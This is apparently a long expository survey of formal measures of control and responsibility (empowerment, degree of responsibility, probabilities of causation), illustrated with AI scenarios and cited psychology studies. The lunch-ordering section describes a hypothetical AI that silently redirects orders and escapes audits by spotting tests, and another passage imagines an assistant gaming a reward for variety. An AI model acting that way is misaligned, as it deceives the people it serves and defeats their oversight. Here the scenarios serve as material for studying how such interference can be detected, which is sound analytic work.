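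As Chockler and Halpern point out, the fuller model gives Suzy a degree of 1 only by allowing an odd possibility, in which Billy, who never misses, throws with nothing in the way and misses. If an analyst rules that out, Billy's throw has to change and Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2. The shopkeeper's score of 1 relies on an equally odd possibility, in which an AI that always checks the door finds it open and leaves it open.

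Halpern (2014) writes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that there isn't necessarily a "right" model. He considers this an advantage, because people who share a definition can then argue about which model better represents the world, as lawyers already do. In the shop, the better model depends on the question. We need the fuller model to find out who locked the door tonight, but the crude one is better for an engineer who wants to know how much the building relies on the shopkeeper. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to check whether a system can tolerate faults, since a part with a degree of 1 is critical. By that test, the fuller model would make the shopkeeper look like a single point of failure, although the AI is there to back her up.

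A fuller model is also harder to analyse. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, by Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), presents the first method guaranteed to find every cause of an event in a model of this kind. They found it practical for models with up to 15 variables, which is very few for a real AI system.

### Should the AI's inaction stay fixed?

Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) later tightened the definition of cause behind these scores. An analyst may now hold other facts at their actual values but may not change them. We can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, but we can no longer suppose that he didn't throw it. Since the other facts never change, the score has to count something else. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou,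 Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes a version that counts the cause along with the facts held fixed. The shopkeeper's action and the AI's inaction make two, so her degree is 1/2 even in the fuller model.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also object to holding an agent's action fixed when the agent would have responded differently. In their example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and always poisons the other drink. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we move the antidote to the wine and hold the poison there too, the victim survives, so under Halpern's definition the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. They write that the bodyguard "had no control over the final outcome".

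Their definition doesn't count the bodyguard as a cause, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim. It still counts the shopkeeper as a cause of the locked door, because the door stays open only if she leaves it unlocked and the AI does nothing. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2. It would be 1 if the backup were her own habit of coming back at five past six to check, because under their definition an agent can't reduce its responsibility by planning to do the same thing again later. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for this problem and a related one changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the scoring method.

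Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, hold policies fixed instead of actions. They look for the smallest groups of agents who could have changed the outcome by following different policies while everyone else kept theirs. In the shop, the shopkeeper and the AI could have left the door open only if both had followed different policies. Baier and colleagues divide responsibility within a group by what each member adds to it on average, so the shopkeeper and the AI get 1/2 each.

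They reject the verdict that only Suzy is responsible, because it depends on Billy's rock missing, which no agent chose. They argue that if two assassins shoot the same person at once, we hold both responsible, whichever bullet lands first. This is persuasive when both people fired, but less so for the AI in the shop, since few people would say it was partly responsible for locking a door it never touched.

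### Frankfurt's cases

Philosophers have argued about backups like this since *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something and will step in, with a threat, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain, only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Jones's lack of alternatives, Frankfurt writes, "played no role at all in leading him to act as he did".

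Like the shopkeeper, Jones has 0 bits of empowerment and, if we hold Black at doing nothing, a degree of responsibility of 1. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), the philosopher John Martin Fischer argued that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can accept Frankfurt's view that responsibility need not require control. Fischer and Mark Ravizza later distinguished regulative control, which requires alternatives, from guidance control, which requires only that the action come from a way of making decisions that responds to reasons (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020).

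Their example is Sally, who is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers right, as her instructor wants. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have turned the car right. Sally has guidance control of the car but not regulative control.

Empowerment comes close to measuring regulative control. The degree of responsibility is only a rough guide to guidance control, because it doesn't depend on how the action came about. If the shopkeeper had knocked the lock shut with her elbow, her degree of responsibility would still be 1. A better test is to vary what the person wants while keeping the instructor or the AI inactive. Sally would then go left if she wanted to, so her goal dependence is 1 bit if left and right are equally likely. The shopkeeper's elbow would have hit the lock whatever she wanted, so her goal dependence is 0.

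The main objection to Frankfurt's example, which philosophers call the dilemma defence, is about how Black knows when to step in. He needs an early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a twitch in Jones's face. If the sign guarantees the decision, Jones's choice was already settled, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still decide the other way after Black has chosen not to intervene, so he has an alternative.

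Alfred Mele and David Robb replied in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) with an example that needs no sign. Black sets up a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it on his own then, and Jones does. Critics answer that blocking every other decision in Jones's brain amounts to determining the one he makes. Alvarez objects to all these examples in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*. They need a mechanism that could make someone perform an action they can't avoid, and she argues that this contradicts what it means to act.

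Neither objection applies to the shop, because the AI doesn't need to predict or produce the shopkeeper's decision. It checks the door after she has gone. It makes the outcome inevitable but not her action, so the two measures still disagree, with empowerment at 0 bits and the degree at 1.

The shop raises the question of whether people can be responsible for outcomes they couldn't have prevented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher William Rowe. You throw a switch that sends a train down a track where a dog is tied. You don't know that Peter is ready to throw the switch if you don't. Rowe says you caused the dog's death and are responsible for it, although you couldn't have prevented it.

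Some of the disagreement comes from how finely we describe the outcome. The shopkeeper has 0 bits of empowerment if the outcome is only that the door is locked, but 1 bit if we also record who locked it, because she could have left it to the AI. Some defenders of the principle that Frankfurt attacked say something similar about Jones, who could at least have failed to make the decision on his own. Frankfurt's allies reply that this alternative is too slight to matter, since Black would then be controlling Jones. The shopkeeper's alternative is more substantial because she can walk away, but she still can't change whether the door ends up locked.

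### An AI that blocks one option

An AI can also block only some alternatives. Suppose an office worker orders lunch each day from restaurant A, B, C or D, and the AI that places the orders silently changes any order for D into an order for A. The worker's four possible orders lead to only three outcomes, so empowerment falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

If the worker always wants A, the AI never changes an order. After 250 working days, the log contains 250 orders for A and 250 lunches from A, so an auditor would find no sign of AI influence. Asking what would have happened on a particular day may not reveal the block either. If the worker had ordered B, lunch would have come from B, so but-for dependence holds. The auditor would have to compare ordering A with ordering D to find the block.

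The AI could go further and redirect C, or both B and C, without leaving any more trace. The table assumes that the worker ordered A and got it. The goal-dependence column assumes a worker who is equally likely to want each restaurant.

| Orders the AI changes to A | Empowerment (bits) | Goal dependence (bits) | But-for dependence | Degree of responsibility | Orders changed if the worker always wants A |
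|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1.58 | 1.5 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.81 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B, C and D | 0 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 |

With all three alternatives blocked, the worker is in the same position as the shopkeeper. The degree of responsibility is 1 in every row because the AI did nothing and we hold its inaction fixed. For a worker who always wants A, goal dependence would be 0 in every row, even with no alternatives blocked.

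The simplest way to find the block is to order from D and see what arrives. Someone who wanted D on a random 1% of days would have a 92% chance of encountering the block at least once in 250 days. An auditor could also combine the logs of many customers, since some probably want D. Both methods would fail if the AI could recognise a test, or if it blocked D only for people who never order from D.

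### An AI that could override everything

The AI in the commuter's self-driving car obeys every button she presses, although it could ignore her and take any of the four routes. She has 2 bits of empowerment if we hold the AI's actual policy fixed, but 0 if we assume the worst policy it could follow, such as taking route 1 every day.

Both figures come from one formula:

Worst-case empowerment = min over π in Π of (max over p(a) of I(A;Y))

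Here Π is the set of AI policies we consider. If Π contains only the actual policy, the formula gives ordinary empowerment. If it contains everything the AI could physically do, the result is 0. The result can also fall in between. For example, if the car's hardware stopped the AI from overriding more than one button, the worst the AI could do would be to merge two routes, leaving the commuter with 1.58 bits.

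The 1.58 bits mean that three of the four routes will remain open, but the commuter doesn't know which three. Whichever route she wants, the AI might be overriding the button for it. Oberman uses the value a person can secure against the worst the AI could do, and on that measure the commuter's guaranteed chance of getting any given route is 0.

Baier and colleagues define a different notion of responsibility for each assumption about what the other agents do. For causal responsibility, they hold everyone else's policy fixed. When the car takes route 2, the commuter could have avoided it by pressing another button, and the AI could have avoided it by steering elsewhere, so each has a share of 1/2. For forward responsibility, an agent must be able to prevent the outcome whatever the others do. Only the AI can do that, so its share is 1 and the commuter's is 0.

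### Is an unused power domination?

Pettit's account of domination implies that we shouldn't rely on the AI's actual policy to judge who is in control. In his terms, someone who can interfere in another person's choices at will dominates that person, even if they never interfere. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave can do as they like only because the master allows it.

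Berlin's point about the prisoner who learns to like prison already counts against saying that the worker controls the lunch orders, even if the worker always wants A. Pettit applies the same reasoning to people who get their way by flattering whoever could stop them. If flattery doesn't make them free, freedom can't depend on the goodwill of the more powerful party. If only the AI's own policy keeps it obedient, the commuter's 2 bits of empowerment depend on something very like goodwill.

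Critics object that this reasoning applies even without an AI. A lorry driver could force the commuter off the road, the council could close her street, and a crowd of strangers could drag her out of the car. If Π includes every such possibility, everyone always has 0 bits, and the measure no longer distinguishes commuters from prisoners. One response is to consider only how likely interference is, but then a slave whose master is reliably kind counts as almost free, which is the conclusion Pettit wanted to avoid.

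A better response is to restrict which policies go into Π. The strangers would have to organise before any agent had the power to drag anyone anywhere, and the lorry driver would probably go to prison. The AI, by contrast, is already in the car, can act alone and immediately, and may face no penalty. The background control that Pettit allows for narrows Π further. If the commuter can switch the AI off as soon as it disobeys, we can leave out the policies she would notice and stop in time. If the off switch takes a minute to work, we can leave out fewer policies.

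A record of obedience isn't enough to exclude a policy from Π. The kind master has a good record too, and the worker's lunch log showed no problems. A hardware limit is a much better reason, because it would still hold if the AI's policy changed. If the manufacturer can replace the AI's software overnight, Π should also include policies that the current version would never follow.

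## What does chance do to each measure?

A car whose hardware forces it to obey may still come to a street closed by a burst pipe. Such chance events don't lower all the measures together. An outcome can depend on every action an agent takes even when the agent has no empowerment over that outcome.

### A hidden coin

A host tosses a fair coin and hides it under a cup. A player guesses heads or tails and wins if the guess is right. If the coin shows heads and the player guesses heads, the win depends on the guess, because they would have lost by guessing tails. The same is true of every win and every loss, because exactly one of the two guesses wins in each round. Nothing else has to change for the outcome to depend on the guess, so the player's degree of responsibility is always 1.

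But each guess wins half the time, so the probability difference and the player's empowerment are both 0. The same is true of the staircase light when someone upstairs sets the other switch by tossing a coin.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) borrows this game from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and compares it with one in which the host ignores the guess and the player wins whenever the coin shows heads. Each guess still wins half the time, but a different guess would never have changed the result.

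### How often does the guess matter?

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define a probability for this kind of dependence. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is the chance that an outcome would occur if the agent took one action and would not occur if the agent took the other:

PNS = P(Y_x = y and Y_x′ ≠ y)

Here Y_x and Y_x′ are the outcomes that would follow actions x and x′ in the same round. Let x be a guess of heads, x′ a guess of tails and y a win. In half the rounds the coin shows heads, so the player would win with heads and lose with tails. PNS is therefore 1/2. In the other half they would win with tails and lose with heads, so the probability that the guess affects the outcome in one direction or the other is 1. If the host ignores the guess, both probabilities are 0.

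To see what an experiment can reveal about PNS, we can sort rounds into four kinds. The player wins with either guess, loses with either guess, wins only with heads, or wins only with tails. PNS is the share of rounds that the player wins only with heads. It can't be more than the rate at which heads wins, or more than the rate at which tails loses. It also can't be less than the winning rate for heads minus the winning rate for tails, because only these rounds can give heads an advantage. This gives Tian and Pearl's bounds:

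max(0, P(Y_x = y) − P(Y_x′ = y)) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(Y_x = y), P(Y_x′ ≠ y))

For the hidden coin, PNS must lie between 0 and 1/2, and narrowing this range requires further assumptions or other data. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) gives a formula for the family of mechanisms that fit the same results. For example, a host who ignores the guess in a random half of the rounds would produce a PNS of 1/4.

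The lower bound is the probability difference, with negative values set to 0. If switching from x′ to x can never turn a win into a loss, PNS equals the probability difference exactly. Similarly, for any number of outcomes, the total variation distance between two actions is the smallest possible chance that switching between them would have changed the outcome. If the distance is 0.3, switching would have changed the outcome in at least 30% of cases, and perhaps in all of them.

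### Why a longer experiment doesn't help

Each round shows the result of one guess, while PNS concerns what both guesses would have done in the same round. As *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, such a quantity involves two different worlds, so nobody can write it in terms of the probabilities from observations and experiments. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much can remain unknown. One of its constructions has 2m yes-or-no variables and 2^m possible mechanisms that all give identical results in every experiment that fixes some of the variables. Someone who knew all those results exactly would still need about m more bits to answer the counterfactual questions.

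The commuter in the self-driving car could face the same problem. Suppose one AI ignores her press and picks one of the four routes at random. Another secretly reassigns the routes to the buttons at random each morning, and then obeys her press. With either AI, every button leads to every route with probability 1/4, so she has 0 bits of empowerment. But her press makes no difference with the first AI, while with the second any other press would have brought a different route. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) uses this pair of mechanisms, with any number of outcomes, to show that ordinary experiments can't settle whether a different choice would have changed the outcome. An auditor who had only the commuter's presses and routes couldn't tell the two AIs apart, but could do so by reading the AI's code or recording each morning's assignment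 of buttons.

Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, get a single figure for PNS by assuming that what would happen under one action is independent of what would happen under the other. For the guessing game this gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is wrong both for the hidden coin and for the host who ignores the guess. They warn that the assumption may fail when an unseen factor affects the result under both actions, and the coin is such a factor.

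The assumption would suit a game in which the host tosses the coin after the guess and a different guess would have led to a fresh toss. A player who won that game couldn't say for certain that the other guess would have lost. Tian and Pearl's own definition requires the hidden circumstances to stay the same when the action changes. They note that this requirement fails for quantum events, whose randomness may not come from any hidden circumstance.

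Records of what people choose for themselves can sometimes add information that an experiment lacks. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a patient, Mr. A, who died after taking a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients on the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. On those figures alone, the drug might have caused as few as one in eight of the deaths among people who took it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who avoided it.

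The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Among the people who avoided it, 28 did die, which accounts for all of those deaths. Both users who died would have survived without the drug, so it killed Mr. A. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to give this clear answer, and real records would usually only narrow the range. In the guessing game, records would add nothing unless the player had peeked.

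### Looking under the cup

A player who sees the coin before guessing can win or lose at will. Their empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit, and the probability difference rises from 0 to 1. The result still depends on the guess in every round, so the measures now agree. If an AI can see the coin and the player can't, the AI has 1 bit of empowerment and the player has 0, although both have the same two guesses available.

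Now suppose looking is the player's first move and guessing is the second. The original definition of empowerment scores sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. "Look, then guess heads" and "look, then guess tails" each win half the time, so the player has 0 bits of empowerment at the start. Ji and colleagues instead score policies that respond to what the agent observes. "Look, then guess what you see" always wins and "look, then guess the opposite" always loses, which gives the player 1 bit. The second figure describes the player better, because a player who wanted to win would use what they saw.

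Hidden coins can also be the reason an average effect is small. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, gives the example of a teaching programme whose average effect is about zero because it helps some students and harms others. A school that can't tell these students apart can't improve its average results with the programme. If a test showed in advance who would benefit, the school could offer the programme only to them.

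### Next month's weather

Chaotic systems work much like the hidden coin. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, tiny differences grow until they affect everything. Lighting a bonfire today will change the detailed weather a month from now, but the person lighting it has no idea which fire would bring rain and which would bring sunshine.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days at that time of year, and that after a month the weather with the fire and the weather without it are as unrelated as the weather in two separate years. The chance of rain on a given day is then 0.3 either way, so the probability difference and empowerment are both 0. Yet the probability that the fire changes whether it rains that day is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Thousands of strangers who lit fires, drove to work or opened windows could each pass the but-for test for the same shower.

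Perfect knowledge would change this, as seeing the coin did. Jung and colleagues point out that in a continuous world without noise, empowerment is at its maximum whenever every action has a distinct result. Someone who could choose among 1,024 different fires, knew the position of every air molecule, and could compute the consequences would have 10 bits of empowerment over next month's weather. Jung and colleagues avoid such results by adding a little random noise to simulations that have none.

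How much noise reduces an agent's control depends on where the noise enters. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) connects a general form of empowerment with "control Lyapunov exponents", which measure how fast a system amplifies the disturbances an agent can make. Strong amplification helps the agent if the only noise is in the final measurement, because a large effect is easier to detect. It doesn't help if the system amplifies unknown disturbances just as fast. If differences double every two days, the effects of the bonfire and of every unmeasured gust all become about 33,000 times as large after a month.

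### Buses that scatter

Some measures go up when chance plays a larger part. Suppose a traveller can take either of two buses, each to a different village. The option count is 2, or 1 bit as a logarithm, and empowerment is also 1 bit. Now suppose each bus serves its own valley and stops for the night at one of four villages there, at random. The traveller could now end up in any of eight villages, so the option count rises to 3 bits. If the traveller is equally likely to take either bus, the entropy of the destination is also 3 bits.

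Someone who knows which bus the traveller took still has 2 bits of uncertainty about the village, so empowerment is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, the same as before. The traveller can choose the valley but not the village, and has at most a 1 in 4 chance of reaching any particular village. If we recorded only the valley, the option count would drop back to 1 bit and empowerment would stay the same.

In a more extreme version, each driver independently picks one of the eight villages. The option count and the entropy are still 3 bits, but the traveller has no empowerment, even though the other bus would have gone to a different village seven times out of eight.

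| Situation | Option count (bits, possible reach) | Outcome entropy (bits, even mix of actions) | Empowerment (bits) | Probability difference | Chance that the other action would have changed the outcome | Best chance of a chosen outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Host ignores the guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Player sees the coin first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
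| Two buses, one village each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two buses, four villages each | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Two buses, any of eight villages | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 |

Engineers like outcome entropy because it is simpler than empowerment, and it is sometimes a fair substitute. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on training mobile robots to move safely, defines the empowerment of a robot whose actions have no random effects as the largest outcome entropy it can produce. To justify this, the paper adds a small random disturbance that is equally strong in every state. Empowerment is then the outcome entropy minus the entropy of the disturbance. Since the disturbance has the same entropy in every state, the state with the most outcome entropy also has the most empowerment.

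This reasoning fails when some places are noisier than others. A robot that ranked bus stops by outcome entropy would send the traveller to the buses with unpredictable destinations instead of fixed ones. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* similarly contrasts empowerment with causal entropic forcing, which picks actions to make a system's future paths as varied as possible. Maximising empowerment favours situations in which the future depends strongly on the agent's actions. An assistant rewarded for variety in a person's life could earn that reward by making their surroundings less predictable.

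### An unreliable lever

Chance lowers both empowerment and probability difference when it makes an action less reliable, but empowerment falls faster. Take the railway lever that works 90% of the time and otherwise sends the train down the wrong branch, and suppose that it wears out:

| How often the lever works | Empowerment (bits) | Probability difference | Chance that the other position would have changed the branch |
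|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 |

Between the first row and the last, the probability difference falls to a quarter of its value and empowerment to about an eighteenth. For a small probability difference d, this lever's empowerment is approximately:

d²/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 d²

The square comes from the shape of the entropy curve. The lever's empowerment is 1 bit minus the entropy of whether it works. That entropy peaks at 1 bit when the lever works half the time, and the curve is flat at its peak. A small step away from 50% therefore lowers the entropy by an amount proportional to the square of the step.

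We can also see this from how many trains an onlooker must watch to work out the lever's position. If the lever works 60% of the time, about 60 of 100 trains go left in one position and about 40 in the other. These counts typically vary by about 5, so the onlooker can usually tell. If it works 51% of the time, the counts are about 51 and 49, and the difference is too small to detect against that variation. The onlooker then needs about 10,000 trains, which give counts of about 5,100 and 4,900 that vary by about 50. With a probability difference one-tenth as large, each train carries about one-hundredth as much information.

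This steep fall depends on the failures being hard to recognise. For the lever that stops the train whenever it fails, empowerment equals d.

Expected benefits shrink only in proportion to the probability difference, d. A treatment that raises a patient's chance of survival from 49% to 51% gives the doctor about 0.0003 bits of empowerment over whether the patient lives. If doctors gave it to a million such patients, about 20,000 more would survive. Someone deciding whether to use the treatment should therefore look at the probability difference.

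As the last column of the table shows, you can't learn much about single trains from either figure. A lever that works 60% of the time might have a fault that reverses its connection for 40% of trains. In that case, the other position would have changed the branch every time. Or the points might jam to the left for 40% of trains and to the right for another 40%, so that the lever affects only 20%. Both faults produce the same probabilities, and a worker who only sees where the trains go can't tell them apart.

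### Responsibility for taking a risk

In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) consider an agent who must choose between a probability p of a bad outcome and a higher probability q. Under strict causation, which they use as a benchmark, an agent is responsible only for making the outcome certain. Someone who raised the risk of a train crash from 1% to 99% would have a responsibility of 0, even if the trains crashed.

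Heitzig and Hiller propose four other scores, all in units of probability. In this simple case, each equals q − p for the riskier choice and 0 for the safer one. The person who raised the risk to 99% gets 0.98, the same as the probability difference, whether or not the trains crash.

The scores ignore luck because Heitzig and Hiller want to prevent "dodging", where agents escape responsibility by pointing to uncertainty about the effects of their actions. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's work on moral luck, the problem of judging people for things beyond their control. If a driver can't control whether a child steps into the road, it is hard to see why that should determine how badly the driver behaved.

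Their example of an election by lottery shows how this differs from but-for dependence. Suppose 100 people vote, 30 of them for a harmful option, and the organiser decides the result by drawing one ballot at random. If the ballot belongs to one of the 30, only that voter passes the but-for test, since changing any other ballot would have made no difference. Whichever ballot the organiser draws, Heitzig and Hiller's scores assign a responsibility of 0.01 to each of the 30 voters and 0.3 to them as a group.

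The four scores can disagree when agents don't know what situation they are in. If the host in the guessing game tosses a fair coin only after the guess, both guesses have a 1/2 chance of losing, so the player's responsibility for a loss is 0 on all four scores. Now suppose the host places the coin by hand before the guess, and the player can't assign a probability to heads. Heitzig and Hiller call this ambiguity, and they treat other people's free choices in the same way. The scores are then:

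| What the score counts | After a wrong guess | After a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the lowest chance of losing that is still possible | 1 | 0 |
| Raising the worst-case chance of losing | 0 | 0 |
| Taking a risk, meaning that some other choice might have been better | 1 | 1 |
| Negligence, meaning more risk than the player had to take | 0 | 0 |

The hidden coin, which the host tosses before the guess, gets the same scores even though its odds are known, because the formulas treat each side it might be showing as a separate possibility. The risk score is the harshest, because it gives the player a responsibility of 1 even if they win. Heitzig and Hiller introduced the negligence score to correct this. The risk and negligence scores agree in other cases. When countries vote on a global emissions limit and the median proposal wins, a country that proposes a limit with a 20% chance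 of triggering a climate tipping point gets 0.2 on both, whatever limit the vote produces.

If the player could have looked under the cup and chose not to, the worst-case score rises from 0 to 1, because looking would have removed any danger of losing. Heitzig and Hiller apply this to the 1970s, when people could have studied whether the Earth was at risk of warming or cooling before deciding how much to emit. The negligence score, despite its name, stays at 0 under their formulas for a player who refuses to look. They found that none of the four scores has all the properties they wanted.

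Ignoring luck makes sense when judging how carefully someone acted, but it is less suitable for deciding who should receive compensation. Mr. A's family needs to know whether the drug killed him, and a score based only on risk would be the same if he had recovered.

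## Which measure matches what people mean by being in control?

A bereaved family and a regulator may need different measures, but "control" is also an everyday word. Psychologists have compared some of these measures with people's judgments about which of two situations they would rather be in, how much control they feel, or who was responsible for a result. A measure that fits one of these judgments may fit another badly.

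### Choosing a room

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, start from the idea that people feel in control when they are ready for whatever goal comes up next. They tested this idea with a game set in virtual rooms, each a three-by-three grid. A gold coin is equally likely to appear on any of the eight outer squares, and the player may be able to collect it with one of the room's actions. Rooms differ in how many actions they offer and in how many squares each action might lead to. On each of 132 trials, 71 participants said which of two rooms they preferred, before knowing where the coin would be. The participants knew the experimenter would then choose the best action available.

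Suppose a gold coin is placed at random on one of eight squares. In one room, the player has two actions, each of which always leads to its own square. The coin is within reach a quarter of the time, and the player can then always get it. In another room, each of the two actions leads at random to one of four squares, and together they cover all eight. The coin is always within reach, but the best action gets there only a quarter of the time. Both rooms give a 1/4 chance of getting the coin and 1 bit of empowerment, so someone who prefers one room must care about something other than these two quantities.

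Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish three notions of control: the number of distinct actions a player has, the number of places the player can reach with certainty, and the number the player has some chance of reaching. They prove that the first suits a player who wants the highest expected reward, the second suits one who wants the best chance of a guaranteed reward, and the third suits one who mainly wants to avoid having no chance of a reward.

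Their adjustable measure, degree-ℓ empowerment, covers all three. It takes the chance of getting to each place with the best action for that place, adjusts these chances by a number ℓ, and combines them. A simple formula that behaves this way is:

Σ_y (max_a p(y | a))^ℓ

At ℓ = 1, both rooms score 2, the number of distinct actions. At ℓ = 0.5, small chances count for more, so the scattering room scores 4 while the reliable room still scores 2. At ℓ = 2, the scattering room falls to 0.5. As ℓ approaches 0, the formula counts every square the agent might reach, and as ℓ becomes very large, it counts only the squares the agent can reach with certainty. Despite its name, this measure is closer to a count of options, with unreliable ones counted partially, than to channel capacity.

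The adjustable measure best described 50 of the 71 participants and predicted more than 80% of choices. A plain count of actions best described another 17, and a model that gave each of the 12 rooms its own score best described the remaining 4. About two thirds of the 50 favoured possible reach and a third favoured certain reach. None of them had an ℓ of 1, the value that maximises expected gold.

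Caution about risk can't explain a preference between the two rooms in our example, because the odds of winning are the same. People may enjoy knowing that they still have a chance of winning, or they may see more squares covered and overestimate their chances. The participants also didn't exercise any control inside the rooms, since the experimenter chose the action. The experiment is good evidence about how people prepare for an unknown goal, but it didn't measure how much control they felt.

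A longer account of the framework, *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, reports two experiments in which people prepared either to seek rewards or to avoid punishments. The measure predicted their preferences in both, so its success doesn't depend on people seeking rewards.

### Machines that make stars

Reliability may matter more to people who have something to make. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of stars, each with three slots. One machine produced the same size from every slot, another a different size from each slot, and the third random sizes.

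Yiu and colleagues call the first machine "purely controllable" because its output is predictable. But choosing a different slot changes nothing, so its user has 0 bits of empowerment over the size, as with the random machine.

After watching the machines produce 27 stars, participants had to make an extra-small star using a slot that the researchers had just added to each machine. 81% of adults and 46% of children correctly chose the new slot on the machine whose star sizes matched its slots. When asked to make hats of particular sizes, adults chose a suitable slot 87% of the time and children 56%. Participants then said which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, and which for play. The reach and empowerment figures below are for the original three slots.

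| Machine | Sizes within certain reach | Sizes within possible reach | Empowerment (bits) | Adults, for work | Children, for work | Adults, for play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size from every slot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18% | 31% | 21% |
| Different size from each slot | 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 75% | 49% | 59% |
| Random size | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Some of these percentages come from the study's test statistics. The paper's figure for adults who kept the random machine for work is 66.7%, which is impossible because 75% kept another one. The test statistics imply that 8 of the 120 adults kept the random machine.

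The most popular machine for work has the most empowerment, and no other machine beats it on either kind of reach, so its popularity fits all three measures. The other two machines are more useful for telling the measures apart, because they have equal empowerment but differ in reach. For work, 22 adults kept the predictable machine and 8 the random one, which suggests a preference for reach that is certain. In the room experiment, most people whose choices fitted the adjustable measure leaned the other way. For play, adults chose these two machines about equally often, and children spread their choices evenly over all three. People's preferences therefore seem to depend on what they want to do, though the comparison between these two machines includes only people who didn't choose the one with the most empowerment.

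In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. On one, the slot determined the star's size, and its brightness was random. On the other, the slot determined the star's brightness, and its size was random. With three slots, each machine gives 1.58 bits of empowerment if the outcome includes both features. But when Yiu and colleagues asked which machine participants would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. For brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. The participants had to know which outcome mattered, as does anyone who calculates empowerment.

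People are interested in having effects from early in life. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, and babies as young as three months kicked to make it move. In similar experiments, babies smiled and cooed when their own actions consistently produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened independently of what they did.

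### Who gets the blame when a team loses?

To test counterfactual measures, researchers have asked people to judge results that have already happened. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) put each of 69 people in a team with three computer players and had them count triangles in complicated drawings. In different versions of the game, the team's result depended on the sum of everyone's errors, the least accurate player or the most accurate player. After each of ten rounds, participants rated every player's responsibility from 0 to 10.

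Suppose a team loses if anyone's count is off by more than 2, and two players are off by 3 and 4. The team would still have lost if only one of them had counted correctly, so but-for dependence gives each player 0. Chockler and Halpern's score gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other fact has to change before either player's count matters. People might instead ignore the rules and assign blame in proportion to each player's error.

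Chockler and Halpern's score had a median correlation of 0.61 with participants' ratings, compared with 0.46 for but-for dependence and 0.42 for the size of the error. It fit best for 52 participants, the size of the error fit best for the other 17, and but-for dependence fit best for none.

These results might also fit a simpler theory, in which everyone who failed shares a fixed amount of blame. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, tested this with a story about four chefs. Two make starters, one makes the main course and one makes dessert. The team needs a good main course, a good dessert and at least one good starter.

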